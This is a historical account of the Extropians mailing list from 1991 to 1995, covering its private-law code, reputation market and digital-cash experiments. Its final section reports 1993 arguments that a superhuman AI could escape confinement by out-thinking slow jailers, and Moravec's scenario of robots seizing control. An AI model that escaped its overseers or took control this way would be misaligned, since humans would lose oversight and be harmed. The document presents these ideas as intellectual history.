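# The Extropians mailing list, 1991 to 1995

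## How the list began, how it was run and what survives of it

The Extropians mailing list was a private email forum for people who expected technology to remove the limits on human life and mostly wanted the state not to interfere. It began in 1991, and the Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California, ran it for most of its existence. Members argued about artificial intelligence, life extension, copying minds into computers, molecular machines and law without government. "Extropy" was their own word for growth in things like intelligence, information, energy and opportunity, meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the list perhaps mattered more than anything else the Institute did, including its conferences.

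Outsiders could not read the list until July 1996. Even now they can read only fragments of its first five years, most of them from a few weeks in the summer of 1993.

### From a magazine to a mailing list

The list grew out of a magazine called *Extropy*. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the first issue came out in August/September 1988 with a print run of 50 copies. The magazine's editors were two friends who went by Max More and Tom Morrow.

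More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics company Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, which he finished in 1995. He chose his new surname as a reminder to keep improving. Morrow was the pseudonym of Tom W. Bell, whose article "Privately Produced Law" introduced one of the group's lasting subjects.

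The email list followed in 1991. The best evidence for that date comes from Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote about electronic cash for the magazine. In a reply to *The Extropian Principles*, Finney (1996) wrote that he had joined in August 1991 and estimated that the list was at or near its fifth anniversary. He had spent that day rereading very old posts, so he was not relying on memory alone. Harry Shapiro, the list's administrator in 1993, also used 1991 in his email signature (Shapiro (1993)). In *Nextropians* (1999), More wrote that the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

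In *History/archive of list* (1996), More wrote that Perry Metzger "originally started this list, though very soon turned it over", but didn't say to whom. People often mistakenly assume that More started it. Metzger stayed on as one of the blunter regulars. In 1993 he was posting from an account at the brokerage Shearson and telling other members that they needed a lesson in free banking.

Published dates for the founding of the Extropy Institute vary. The best supported is 1992, which Bostrom gives and which fits the order of issues of the magazine *Extropy*. The contents list on the wiki Reboil puts More's announcement "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches" in issue 9, and the Internet Archive's copy of issue 10 is dated 1993. If 1992 is right, the list is about a year older than the organisation that people remember as its founder.

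Robin Hanson, now an economist, was another early regular. In the summer of 1993 he still described himself on the list as an amateur in economics and said he wanted to study it. He had already published a proposal in *Extropy* for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims so that the price reflects what the bettors jointly believe. The 1993 digests also include messages from well-known people outside the founding circle, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist David Friedman, who had written a standard book on how a society might do without a state.

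### What members had in common

On 16 July 1993 Hanson tried to sum up what the people on the list believed. He wrote in the Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993) that they "(somewhat)" shared a vision of the future, and he listed nanotechnology, AI, cryonics, uploading, space colonisation and private law.

Nanotechnology had a more specific meaning then than it does today. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. If matter is just arranged atoms, a machine that can place atoms can in principle turn coal into diamond, or diseased tissue into healthy tissue.

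Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger argued in 1962 that chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature, so a frozen body could be kept until medicine had improved enough to revive it. The main problem is that ice crystals damage cells. Drexler's machines, which would be able to rearrange molecules, might repair a frozen brain one cell at a time. This is a large part of why the same people tended to care about both cryonics and Drexler's machines.

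Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Bostrom breaks it into three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices. The second is to work out the network of neurons from the scan and add models of how each type of neuron behaves. The third is to run the whole thing on a powerful computer. If it works, the result is a program with the original person's memories and personality. People sympathetic to the idea disagreed about whether that program *is* the original person.

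The idea of private law was based on a more general one, spontaneous order, which is order that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone planning it. The usual example is a market, where nobody decides how much bread a city needs, but bakers adjust how much they bake in response to prices. Max More saw the same pattern in evolution, ecosystems and the brain. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), he argued that central control by experts cannot work because prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather.

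The *Principles* were More's statement of the attitudes that Extropians held in common "to various degrees". Version 2.6, dated January 1996, has five:

- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and no permanent political, biological or psychological limits.
- Self-Transformation: continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement, through reason and experiment.
- Dynamic Optimism: positive expectations that lead to action, as opposed to faith that things will turn out well.
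- Intelligent Technology: science and technology as the means of getting past inherited limits.
- Spontaneous Order: support for decentralised, voluntary ways of coordinating people.

The initials spell BEST DO IT SO.

The *Principles* had not yet taken this form in 1991. They first appeared in issue 6 of the magazine and were revised at least twice by issue 11. When Finney looked at a copy that More had posted in the mailing list's early days, he found neither Intelligent Technology nor Spontaneous Order. Instead, it had Cooperative Diversity, which he thought was a similar idea to Spontaneous Order. Finney half preferred the old name because, he pointed out, everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too. That seems a fair criticism of the name but less so of the principle, since More specified coordination that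 is voluntary as well as unplanned.

The change had come by July 1993, when a member who called himself "only barely Extropian" teased the others about their belief in spontaneous order, saying it meant that no disaster would count as a problem in the long run. In the 1996 version, More openly listed democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems that people were leaving behind. He later moved away from this view. Version 3.1, as the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy* reproduces it, has seven principles, with Open Society in place of Spontaneous Order.

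### The list in 1993

Members could receive the list as a digest, a bundle of recent posts in one long email. The digest of 17 July 1993 holds 22 messages in about 70 kilobytes. Seven are about the Hawthorne Exchange, a play-money market in members' reputations. The others include posts on free will and nanotechnology, a job advertisement for software engineers and a dietitians' position paper on vegetarianism. Posters often began their subject lines with a tag such as NANO, PHIL or CHAT, so that readers could see what to skip.

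The digests were only roughly daily. One from July 1993 was number 394, so if the count started in January, about two had gone out each day. Later that month, one *Extropians Digest* (1993) reached More's mailbox less than two minutes before another.

The list ran on a computer lent by the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may copy and change, and its address was at MIT. Shapiro looked after this setup, took formal complaints and could suspend a topic. That July he declared a moratorium on an argument about whether rituals improve the mind. The list also had its own legal code. Shapiro later took a new name, as More and Morrow had, and by the end of July he was signing himself Harry S. Hawk, Electronic Communications Officer of the Institute.

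Shapiro planned to move everyone on the list to new software, 30 or 40 users a day, starting on 9 August 1993. His plan survives in a member's reply in the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July. The new address would probably be extropians@extropy.org, though he warned that this might change. The digest of 9 August still gave the MIT address for replies, but the move had happened by June 1994, when the list's weekly statistics came from extropy.org.

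In the digest of 1 August 1993, a member announced that he was leaving for a while because the list took up too much of his time and disk space. He suggested, for about the fifth time, splitting it into a serious list and a chatter list. Traffic later collapsed, at least temporarily. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to another mailing list, records 24 messages from 21 people in one week. They totalled about 61 kilobytes, less than the single digest of 17 July 1993. One week isn't enough to establish a trend, but Wilson had also noticed the drop.

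The list's software dated each message using the list's own calendar. The July 1993 digests give the year as "373 P.N.O.", and at least one member used the same system in his signature. The abbreviation most likely stands for "post Novum Organum", since 373 years before 1993 was 1620, when Francis Bacon published the *Novum Organum*, his argument for a science built on observation. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it would suit a group that wanted to date history from the scientific method instead of the birth of Christ.

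Greg Burch, a director of the Institute, recalled in *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that for "a significant period" only Institute members and other paying subscribers could join the list. It is unclear when the charge began. It can hardly have been tied to Institute membership in 1991 if the Institute dates from 1992, and the notice at the head of the 17 July digest explains how to subscribe without mentioning a fee. Burch wrote that the charge ended with a change of software and server "a little over three years" before August 1998, which would mean 1995. But More announced a move to a new server, under a new administrator, in July 1996. If both men meant the same move, Burch was off by a year, and More's date is safer because he wrote it at the time.

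### The privacy rule

The digest of 17 July 1993 opened with a reminder that the list was private and that nobody could forward a message without its author's permission. The digests of 26 July, 1 August and 9 August left the reminder out. Metzger also added the line "redistribute only with permission" to his own posts.

Members later disagreed about the rule's purpose. In August 1996 Tim Freeman, in *History/archive of list*, suggested two benefits. People could speak without their views getting back to an employer, and some thought that sending copyrighted material to a private list did not count as publishing it. Freeman doubted that either was the real cause. He guessed that the rule came about because someone had once tried to sell the list's archives on AMIX, an early online market for information.

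More confirmed the point about employers. He didn't think copyright had been a reason, though he said it sounded like Metzger's line of thinking, and he recalled nothing like the AMIX story. As far as he knew, the list had always been private. The worry about employers is plausible, because many members wrote from work. The 17 July digest alone has posts from accounts at three computing firms, Sun Microsystems, Synopsys and Intergraph. Freeman objected that the rule protected members poorly. He argued that anyone with something to hide would do better to use an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's name from an email, than to trust every subscriber's discretion. More agreed, and gave this as one reason for opening the list up.

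### What survives

The rule limited later readers' access to the list more than contemporaries'. A public archive would have needed permission from a great many people, and Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". In *is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996), More confirmed that no archive of the first five years existed and that the current one had started only a couple of weeks earlier.

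He meant a public archive. Eight days later, in *Old Extropians Archives* (1996), he mentioned that he had almost all the posts from those five years, mostly on floppy disks. Hanson had many megabytes of posts too, and proposed a way to publish them. One volunteer would collect everyone's private copies and permissions, and a program would then delete the words of anyone who had not agreed, including where other people quoted them. More backed the idea and asked for volunteers. Three years later the old posts were still not public. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young member, protested in capital letters that the list had thrown away part of humanity's heritage, More told him to relax, saying that he still had practically all of it and believed at least a couple of others did as well.

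Some of it is now on a public website, which holds digests from at least 17 July to 9 August 1993. These are very probably More's copies, because their delivery lines carry his address at the University of Southern California and they sit in folders with names like "disk-16" and "disk-18", which fits what he said about floppies. It is not known who put them online or when. They don't seem to be the result of Hanson's plan, since they show no sign of the deletions he wanted. If the disks were numbered in order from 1, there were at least fifteen earlier ones.

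The magazine is much better preserved than the list. In a LessWrong post, Deku-shrub described assembling most of the issues from 1988 to 1996, and scans are online. The issues are good evidence of what More and his contributors chose to publish, but a poor guide to how members argued from day to day.

The large archive of the list that most people now consult begins in July 1996. A searchable version appeared in March 2026 and has since grown to 256,000 messages spanning 20 years (*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*). Accounts that draw on this archive describe the later list. One is *a double feature on the extropians*, whose author was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the list contained. Burch remembered that the early members by and large knew each other off the list. But after the fee was dropped, many newcomers knew neither the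 founders nor one another, and anyone could read what they wrote.

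## Private law and a market in reputations

Members of the Extropians list tested some of their political ideas on themselves. Between about 1992 and 1994 they used a legal code with charges and penalties, a stock market in one another's reputations, and software that let each reader filter out whatever they found tiresome. The theory behind the legal code came from the magazine.

### Law that people choose and pay for

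In spring 1991 *Extropy* published Tom Morrow's case for law without a state, and a British libertarian group reprinted it that year under his real name, Tom Bell. In *Privately Produced Law*, Bell (1991) argued that a state could contract out its soldiers, police and mint and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law. He thought libertarians were arguing about the wrong things when they debated whether private firms could run the police or the army.

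Much of Bell's article is history. Among the Anglo-Saxons, groups of ten to twelve people vouched for each other's behaviour and paid each other's fines, so each group had a reason to watch its members and expel troublemakers. Nobody would deal with a person who had no group. Bell saw modern equivalents in insurers and credit bureaus. He also pointed to commercial arbitration, in which both sides take their dispute to a private judge. The American Arbitration Association received 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980.

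Bell's future legal system would work mostly through insurance. Suppose a customer refuses to pay you and won't go to court. You claim on your legal insurance, and your insurer compensates you and takes over your right to sue. It then contacts the customer's insurer and arranges a hearing. If the customer loses, his premiums rise sharply or he loses his cover, and an industry credit bureau warns other insurers about him. If he has no insurance, your insurer can pursue him directly or sell the claim to a bounty hunter. At worst, he ends up in a workhouse until he has paid the debt.

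The obvious objection to private law is that rival legal systems would go to war. Bell answered that war is expensive, and that a firm which can't tax has to pass the cost on to customers who can go elsewhere. He argued that if the firm started taxing them, it would have become a state, so its crimes would count against states and not against private law. That argument is a bit too convenient, since people fear precisely that private law would end this way. Bell saw the problem and added that a would-be tyrant would find no capital to seize and a great many protection agencies in his way, but he offered no guarantee. In a note, he said that he did not consider himself an anarcho-capitalist, someone who wants markets to replace the state altogether, but that he had not yet heard a convincing defence of the state.

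Members of the list found other weak points. In the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August 1993, David Friedman explained why private law would probably not protect copyrights and patents, even if people would be better off with them. In his version of private law, protection agencies agree in pairs on the rules between their customers. If B, a reader, agrees to respect the copyright of A, a writer, the licence fees only move money from B to A. But they must also pay to negotiate and enforce the deal, and B goes without some books that A has priced too high. In return, A writes very slightly more, because one more person is paying. Most of that benefit goes to people who copy A's work for free. The share that counts in the bargain between A and B is only 1/(1+N), where N is the number of people who haven't agreed to pay. If N is 999, the extra writing has to be worth a thousand times what A and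 B lose through the deal before they would agree to it. Friedman called this a flaw in his system, though not a fatal one.

Bell had expected most private courts to settle on a basic rule against aggression. Finney pointed out on the list in July 1997 that this need not happen. If a large majority despises some libertarian rule, living under it could cost more than its supporters can pay. Robin Hanson proposed a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. Private firms would choose and enforce the law, and a central government would stop them from colluding.

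### Charges, warnings and filters

The list's own code was much simpler. Ray Cromwell, a student who wrote software for the list, described it in May 1994 to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list on cryptography and privacy that shared many members with the Extropians list. Tim May, a founder of the Cypherpunks who had posted heavily on the Extropians list, quoted Cromwell's description in *Extropians Justice* (May, 1994) to disagree with it.

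The list's code banned verbal assaults in heated debates. Anyone who felt insulted could press charges, and if there was evidence, the offender usually got a warning. After three warnings, he lost the right to post for 24 to 72 hours so that things could cool down. Cromwell said the list had needed the code because it was averaging 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them from a handful of people.

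May thought the code had made matters worse. He blamed it for dozens of flame wars because it encouraged people to file charges and countercharges and then argue endlessly about the judgements. He wrote that a formal code invites "law hacking" by people with a grudge. He preferred the Cypherpunks' approach of having almost no rules and waiting for troublemakers to leave.

Cromwell conceded that May's account was "all true" and that there had been huge debates over whether the system was fair. He said that things had since settled down and that members now rarely used the system. But by then the most active posters had left and the list had started charging, so the calm is weak evidence that the code worked. Cromwell still didn't accept that doing without rules was better. He argued that the Cypherpunks had a notorious pest of their own, and that without filters everyone had to sort through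 the pest's messages.

Members also tried to settle arguments with bets, which in theory make people check their facts. May remembered that a challenge usually led to more public argument, about the terms, the judging and who would hold the money. Someone once asked him to judge a dispute about quantum computers, and he declined. He could recall only one fairly good outcome, a bet involving Hanson. Cromwell agreed that bets worked better in theory than in practice, but he had noticed that when Metzger offered to stake a huge sum, the other person often went quiet, which ended the quarrel without showing who was right.

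The list also let members set up rival justice systems, as in Bell's article. In *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, May (1997) recalled founding one with himself as its only member. The rules didn't prevent this, so no other system could bind him. In his *Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to Cypherpunk ideas, May called the competing codes "not very successful".

This was a poor test of private law, though. In Bell's scheme, a man who answers only to himself can't get insurance, so people refuse to do business with him. On the list, May had no business to lose, and anyone who distrusted his one-man court could do little except stop reading him. The list's owner also kept the final say. When a member forged a message to look as if it came from Metzger, the administrator removed the forger, and according to Cromwell the Institute had given the administrator full authority to do so.

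Cromwell and Harry Shapiro, the administrator, put more hope in software. Readers could stop receiving a discussion by sending a command that began with "::exclude". According to May, they could also block a person, ask for only certain topics, or call up a single message from someone they had blocked. Cromwell said in September 1993 that he had written the program from scratch, apart from the message format and the Extropian date, which came from Metzger's older code. By 1994 he was calling this approach "personal justice". It needed no verdict, because each reader decided what to ignore.

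### How quiet the list became

May left in January 1994 after 19 months. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) recalled that Metzger had also left by early 1994, each for his own reasons. When Wilson passed the list's statistics on to the Cypherpunks that June, he remarked to May on how quiet the list had become since May left.

Those statistics show just 24 messages. Their heading gives the dates as 23 May to 3 June, which is twelve days, but the daily averages are correct only if the count covers seven. The rate was 3.4 messages a day if the count covers seven days, or two a day if it covers twelve.

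Both figures are tiny compared with the traffic in 1993. By May's account, the list was busier than the Cypherpunks list for most of that year. Cromwell's figure of 150 to 300 messages a day was probably a peak. The digest of 17 July 1993 contains 22 messages written over about twenty hours, and even if a second digest of the same size covered the same day, the total would be under 50.

The slump seems to have lasted. May heard in January 1996 that the list had less than one message a day, and a year later that it was back to about 40 messages a day and had dropped its fee. Both reports are second-hand, but the later one fits with the list's opening to the public in July 1996. So the 24 messages look fairly typical of 1994 to early 1996, but not at all typical of the list's busiest years.

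If most of the traffic came from a handful of people, losing two of them could explain a good part of the fall. May also blamed the subscription fee, which he said the list introduced partly to pay for the filters' computing time. The fee probably started between September 1993, when Cromwell described a proposed charge of $5 to $10 a year, and May 1994, when he wrote that the list had gone commercial.

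### The Hawthorne Exchange

The most elaborate experiment was the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEx, which Brian Holt Hawthorne ran by email from his workplace at Sun Microsystems. People could register a reputation, issue shares in it (usually 10,000) and sell some of them for a play currency called the thorne. There were also shares in ideas such as AI, organisations such as the cryonics company Alcor, and famous people such as the novelist Vernor Vinge. One member accidentally sent the whole list the order "sell mwm 100 20", which presumably meant 100 shares of MWM at 20 thornes each.

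Every night the exchange published its prices. These are some of the entries for 25 July 1993, from the *Extropians Digest* of the next day:

| Share | Last price (thornes) | Shares issued | Shares outstanding | Market value (thornes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEX (the exchange itself) | 100.00 | 10,000 | 3,168 | 316,800 |
| TCMAY (Tim May) | 2.00 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| HFINN (Hal Finney) | 10.00 | 10,000 | 1,005 | 10,050 |
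| P (Perry Metzger) | 25.00 | 1,000,000 | 66 | 1,650 |
| VINGE (Vernor Vinge) | 0.20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The market value is the last price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, so Finney's 1,005 shares at 10 thornes were worth 10,050 thornes. The whole market was worth 418,878 thornes, and the exchange's own shares made up about three quarters of that. Metzger's price of 25 was based on 66 shares out of a million. At that price, the full million would have been worth 25 million thornes, about sixty times the entire market. Metzger's price was 125 times Vinge's, and the same ratio would apply to their reputations if the prices measured reputation.

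The totals could also mislead. When an owner split a share, the exchange erased its last price, which left the share out of the total until someone traded it again. The next night's total, in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, was 11,844 thornes lower. A share called H, worth 12,500 the day before, had split that night, so the market had probably hardly moved.

By then members knew that prices were easy to rig. Heath Goebel and his brother had openly pushed up their own prices. In the *Extropians Digest* of 17 July, Goebel said that if he had only written about the problem, people would have ignored him, as they had ignored another member who raised it. He thought the exchange had introduced new rules only because the brothers had abused the old ones. Hawthorne disagreed. He said that he had drafted the new rules before those trades, and that the brothers had told him what they were doing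 and even suggested how to prevent it.

Nick Szabo, later known for his work on digital contracts, thought some shares were selling for over 1,000 times their worth and that prices mostly measured skill at price-fixing. But he praised Goebel for making the matter public. He also asked the exchange to publish its accounts, and advertised a newsletter, at 100 thornes an issue, on overpriced shares.

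Metzger denied that he had manipulated his own price. He thought most people held nearly all of their own shares, so there was often no real buyer or seller to set a price. That explanation fits his own 66 shares very well. Ordinary stock exchanges deal with this problem by requiring companies to sell a good part of their shares to the public. The new rules seem to have done something similar, because a week later Metzger offered about 300,000 of his shares for private sale to comply with them.

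Some members disliked regulating the market, and one joked about evolving their own version of the American financial regulator. But an exchange that sets rules for people who are free to trade elsewhere is close to what Bell meant by private law. The harder question was whether better rules could make the prices meaningful.

Finney doubted it, arguing on 26 July that share prices would match reputations only as long as everyone believed that they did. If prices drifted a little, traders who had relied on the match would begin to doubt it and follow the prices instead. Prices would then drift further, until they had nothing to do with reputation. He thought that dollars were different because millions of mortgage contracts oblige banks to accept dollars and hand over the title to a house in return, whereas nobody had to accept a thorne. Without some such grounding, he wrote, "the market will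 surely collapse".

May later described using his first thornes, the exchange's currency, to drive up the price of his own reputation, then paying another member $15 in real money for many more thornes. When he left in January 1994, he had the largest portfolio on the exchange.

It's less clear that Finney was right about the currency. Koning (2017) found in *The bootstrapping of Thorne, Magic Money, and Cyberbucks* that people did sell old books and papers for thornes. A dollar cost between 100 and 1,000 thornes, so the whole market of 25 July was worth between about $420 and $4,200. HEx closed in 1994, and Koning takes this as proof that Finney was right. But an exchange run by one volunteer can close for many reasons, and Bitcoin, which Finney helped to start, has since held a price for years though nothing backs it either.

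### Electronic cash and the Cypherpunks

Finney did believe in a kind of digital money invented by the cryptographer David Chaum. He had already explained it in his article "Protecting privacy with electronic cash", in the tenth issue of the magazine, the Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993).

Chaum wanted digital coins that a bank could verify but not trace. The customer makes up a serial number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the bank. The bank signs the disguised number and takes the money from the customer's account. The customer then removes the disguise, which leaves the bank's signature on the original number. When a shop hands in the coin, the bank recognises its own signature and pays, but it can't tell whose account the coin came from.

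*Digital Cash*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, describes Finney's efforts to get other Extropians involved in digital cash. Szabo moved to Amsterdam to work for Chaum's company, DigiCash. He had complained that people could move thornes between accounts without digital signatures or any public record.

In September 1993 Cromwell suggested a currency that would also have met Finney's objection. Each subscriber would pay the yearly fee and get digital money in return, backed by the list's own services, to spend on sending messages and using the filters. Members could trade the money on HEx, and Chaum's method would stop the administrators from tracking it. By May 1994 members had accounts with "list credits", so Cromwell and Shapiro had built at least part of the system.

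Cromwell made the suggestion on the Cypherpunks list, where Finney, Szabo, Metzger, May and Bell also posted. In November 1995 Bell was still arguing that law was moving from the state to private sources, and gave arbitration as his example (Bell 1995).

Experiments with money continued on the Cypherpunks list after HEx. In February 1994 an anonymous programmer released Magic Money, a program that let anyone issue digital coins using Chaum's method, and members soon created currencies with names like Tacky Tokens. By May 1994, Finney was reporting that people had offered services for the coins but nobody had bought them. Stronger cryptography wasn't enough to make people use a play currency. When Cypherpunks proposed reputation markets and paid posting for their own list in 1997, Tim May told them to look first at what had happened to the Extropians.

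### How outsiders saw the politics

Ed Regis profiled the Extropians in the magazine *Wired* in October 1994. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, credits the profile with greatly raising their visibility. The writer Giulio Prisco recalled in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that he joined the list after reading it.

The British *Observer* followed in March 1995 with a cover story, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), which was mostly about uploading, cryonics and the Extropians' way of life. McClellan was amused by much of it, but admitted that More argued so calmly that it was easy to be drawn in. The article's main political proposal was More's idea of privatising the oceans and the air. More argued that anyone can pollute them without paying because nobody owns them, whereas an owner would have a reason to look after them. He didn't explain the hard part, which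 is how anyone could fence off air. When McClellan raised elitism, More replied that Extropians were open to everyone and that the benefits would eventually reach people beyond the rich West.

McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. He also wrote that committed members posted "vast transhumanist tracts on a nightly basis". That description would have been fair in 1993 but is hard to reconcile with the traffic figures from 1994 and 1996. By 1995 the list probably had many more readers than writers.

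Hughes, a sociologist, made the most sustained political criticism. He wanted transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, to support democratic government and public regulation. He saw Extropian politics as the outlook of well-off American men who regarded the state, and any kind of equality, as threats to their self-improvement. He argued that they had little to offer anyone worried about whether new technologies would be safe or fairly shared. He cited a 2002 poll of the list in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists and more than 80% were men.

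By then More had changed his position. In 2000 he wrote that Extropian ideas were not "libertarian" as such and could fit several kinds of free society, and that liberty had to come with responsibility. Hughes accepted that the shift was real, but noted that More's recommended reading list still leaned heavily towards anarcho-capitalism.

Hughes's poll came nearly a decade after the experiments with law and thornes, so it can't show how uniform the early list was. The digests include at least some dissent. In July 1993 the member who called himself "only barely Extropian" told the others he would like to move to Denmark and try 50% taxation.

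## Robots, superhuman intelligence and the Singularity

Members of the list also argued about what would happen to people once machines could do everything people do. Some worried about jobs, others about whether humans would survive. Most of what survives of the argument from the early years dates from the second half of July 1993, and much of it concerns one book chapter by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

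### What members had read by 1993

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that robots would overtake humans and become their heirs. An early issue of *Extropy* reviewed the book. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected reptile-like ones within about ten years. In March 1993 the magazine printed his *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), which argued that human minds would be clumsy in a purely digital world and would lose out to minds designed for it.

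Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, had used the word "singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He argued that once something much smarter than people exists, we can no longer predict what will happen.

Members very likely discussed all this on the list, but for the time before July 1993 the only evidence is the magazine and what people later remembered.

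Vinge presented the best-known version of the idea in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

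Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Someone might build a computer that was "awake" and smarter than any human. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades.

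Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine under control. He compared confining it to locking you in a house with jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that a year for you is about half a minute for them. Within a few of your years, you could probably come up with helpful advice that would also free you. The alternative was to build in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots must obey people and not harm them. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would also make the machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. This second argument assumes that people are free to build the more dangerous machines, which Moravec's plan was partly meant to prevent.

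### Hanson asks what to worry about

On 16 July 1993 Robin Hanson asked the list which problems its favourite technologies were likely to cause. In his post, which appeared in the next day's *Extropians Digest*, he suggested that people who dislike risk should start with what could go wrong, because a few large downsides can outweigh many upsides. He judged a problem's size by how bad it would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it was and how soon it might come. He also wanted members to choose problems where they had an advantage over others, for instance because few other people took those problems seriously. He thought the end of the universe would be devastating and was quite likely, but was so far away that thinking about it now would achieve very little.

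He then gave twenty examples, without ranking them. "Insolent AI" came third, after grey goo (self-copying nanomachines that consume their surroundings) and nanotechnology breakthroughs that upset the balance of power. The others included world government, nuclear war, genocide with biological weapons, wars with aliens and igniting the sun. He didn't explain "insolent", but the word suggests a servant who answers back more than a machine that kills everyone. He hoped subscribers would pick out the biggest problems and then hold a separate discussion about how to deal with each.

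People on the list mostly named whatever already worried them. Heath Goebel named the growing power of the state. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, was worried about the first fifteen years of "real" robots. He suspected that machines would replace about 90% of workers in most countries. He expected that governments would not see this coming, that the profits would go to the owners, and that most people would have no money and no idea what to do with themselves. He thought the long run would be rather pleasant. For the short run, he advised buying a private security firm or taking up creative work, and he pointed out that anyone on the list could already think of 500 things they would rather do than their job.

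The science fiction writer who called himself "only barely Extropian" shared this fear. He complained that other members kept telling him robots would create new jobs and the real obstacles were unions and the minimum wage. He expected a large underclass that nobody would want to employ. In one of his stories, private prisons put chips in prisoners' brains and use the prisoners as industrial robots, because human bodies repair themselves and see better than any machine of the time.

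Hanson had said he was less interested in hearing what people did *not* consider a problem, but he got such replies anyway. In the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, one member saw something close to Luddism in the posts about robots. He argued that there will always be more possible products than anyone can make, so somebody has to choose between them, and humans could specialise in choosing. He thought Americans already did this with goods from Japan. Dave Krieger, a software engineer, replied that this couldn't last, because American consumers would eventually run out of capital. Krieger's point seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, since people can keep choosing what to buy only while they have something to buy it with.

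### Moravec's plan for an age of robots

Moravec had also sent the list a chapter from his next book. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

| Dates | Power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects |
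| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating an action before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

He based the figures on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina and ten trillion, or about 10,000,000 MIPS, to match a whole brain. By that estimate, the last figure in the table is too low. He also wrote that computing power grew a thousandfold every twenty years, which is about thirtyfold every ten years, so he may have meant 30,000,000.

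Moravec expected that once robots did all the work, wages would disappear and the people who owned the robots would get everything. He thought voters, who would all still be human, would put up with this only briefly. They would tax the robot-run companies to fund pensions and lower the retirement age until everyone received a pension from birth.

The companies would need to stay obedient while becoming far more intelligent than the voters. Moravec proposed separating their planning from their motives. Powerful reasoning programs would work out what to do, but much simpler programs would determine which outcomes the company treated as good or bad. The law would require these simpler programs to include an elaborate version of Asimov's rules, perhaps all of corporate law. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies band together against any that went wrong, and companies that grew too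 big would have to split up. He admitted that the machines might sometimes interpret the laws creatively, so the laws would need adjusting for a time.

Under Moravec's proposal, people could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their pension, their vote and their home on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space. Moravec called these emigrants Exes, and used the same name for companies that had lost their ties to Earth. No law would bind the Exes in space, and the slower ones would probably be consumed by faster ones.

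Moravec expected that companies competing for customers would understand human psychology well enough to steer people as adults steer toddlers. But those same people would vote on the laws that controlled the companies, a problem he didn't resolve in the chapter.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson reviewed the chapter on 25 July, and his review appeared in the next day's *Extropians Digest*. He thought that Moravec was sloppier about economics and politics than about physics, and that Moravec had really described two futures, a peaceful socialist Earth and a ruthless scramble in space. He asked why, if people had the power to impose laws on robots on Earth, they could not do the same in the rest of the solar system. He also asked why slow-growing socialism would survive on Earth if competition would wipe it out in space.

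Moravec replied the next day, in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, and largely conceded the point. He wrote that the "easiest future" was one in which robots seized control at the first opportunity and biology was "a dead duck". His plan would hold the robots off a little longer, because Earth was a special place with well-organised defences, but only until the end of the chapter.

He then posted the start of the next chapter, in which the Exes turn matter into computers. The conversion spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, and Earth's robot defenders are helpless against it. Moravec offered the consolation that the Exes might preserve Earth as a simulation. He calculated that everyone alive would fit into 10^28 bits, and that the matter in one human body could in principle store 10^45. Hanson's objection that the laws protect humans only while the Exes are too weak or too far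 away to matter therefore stands.

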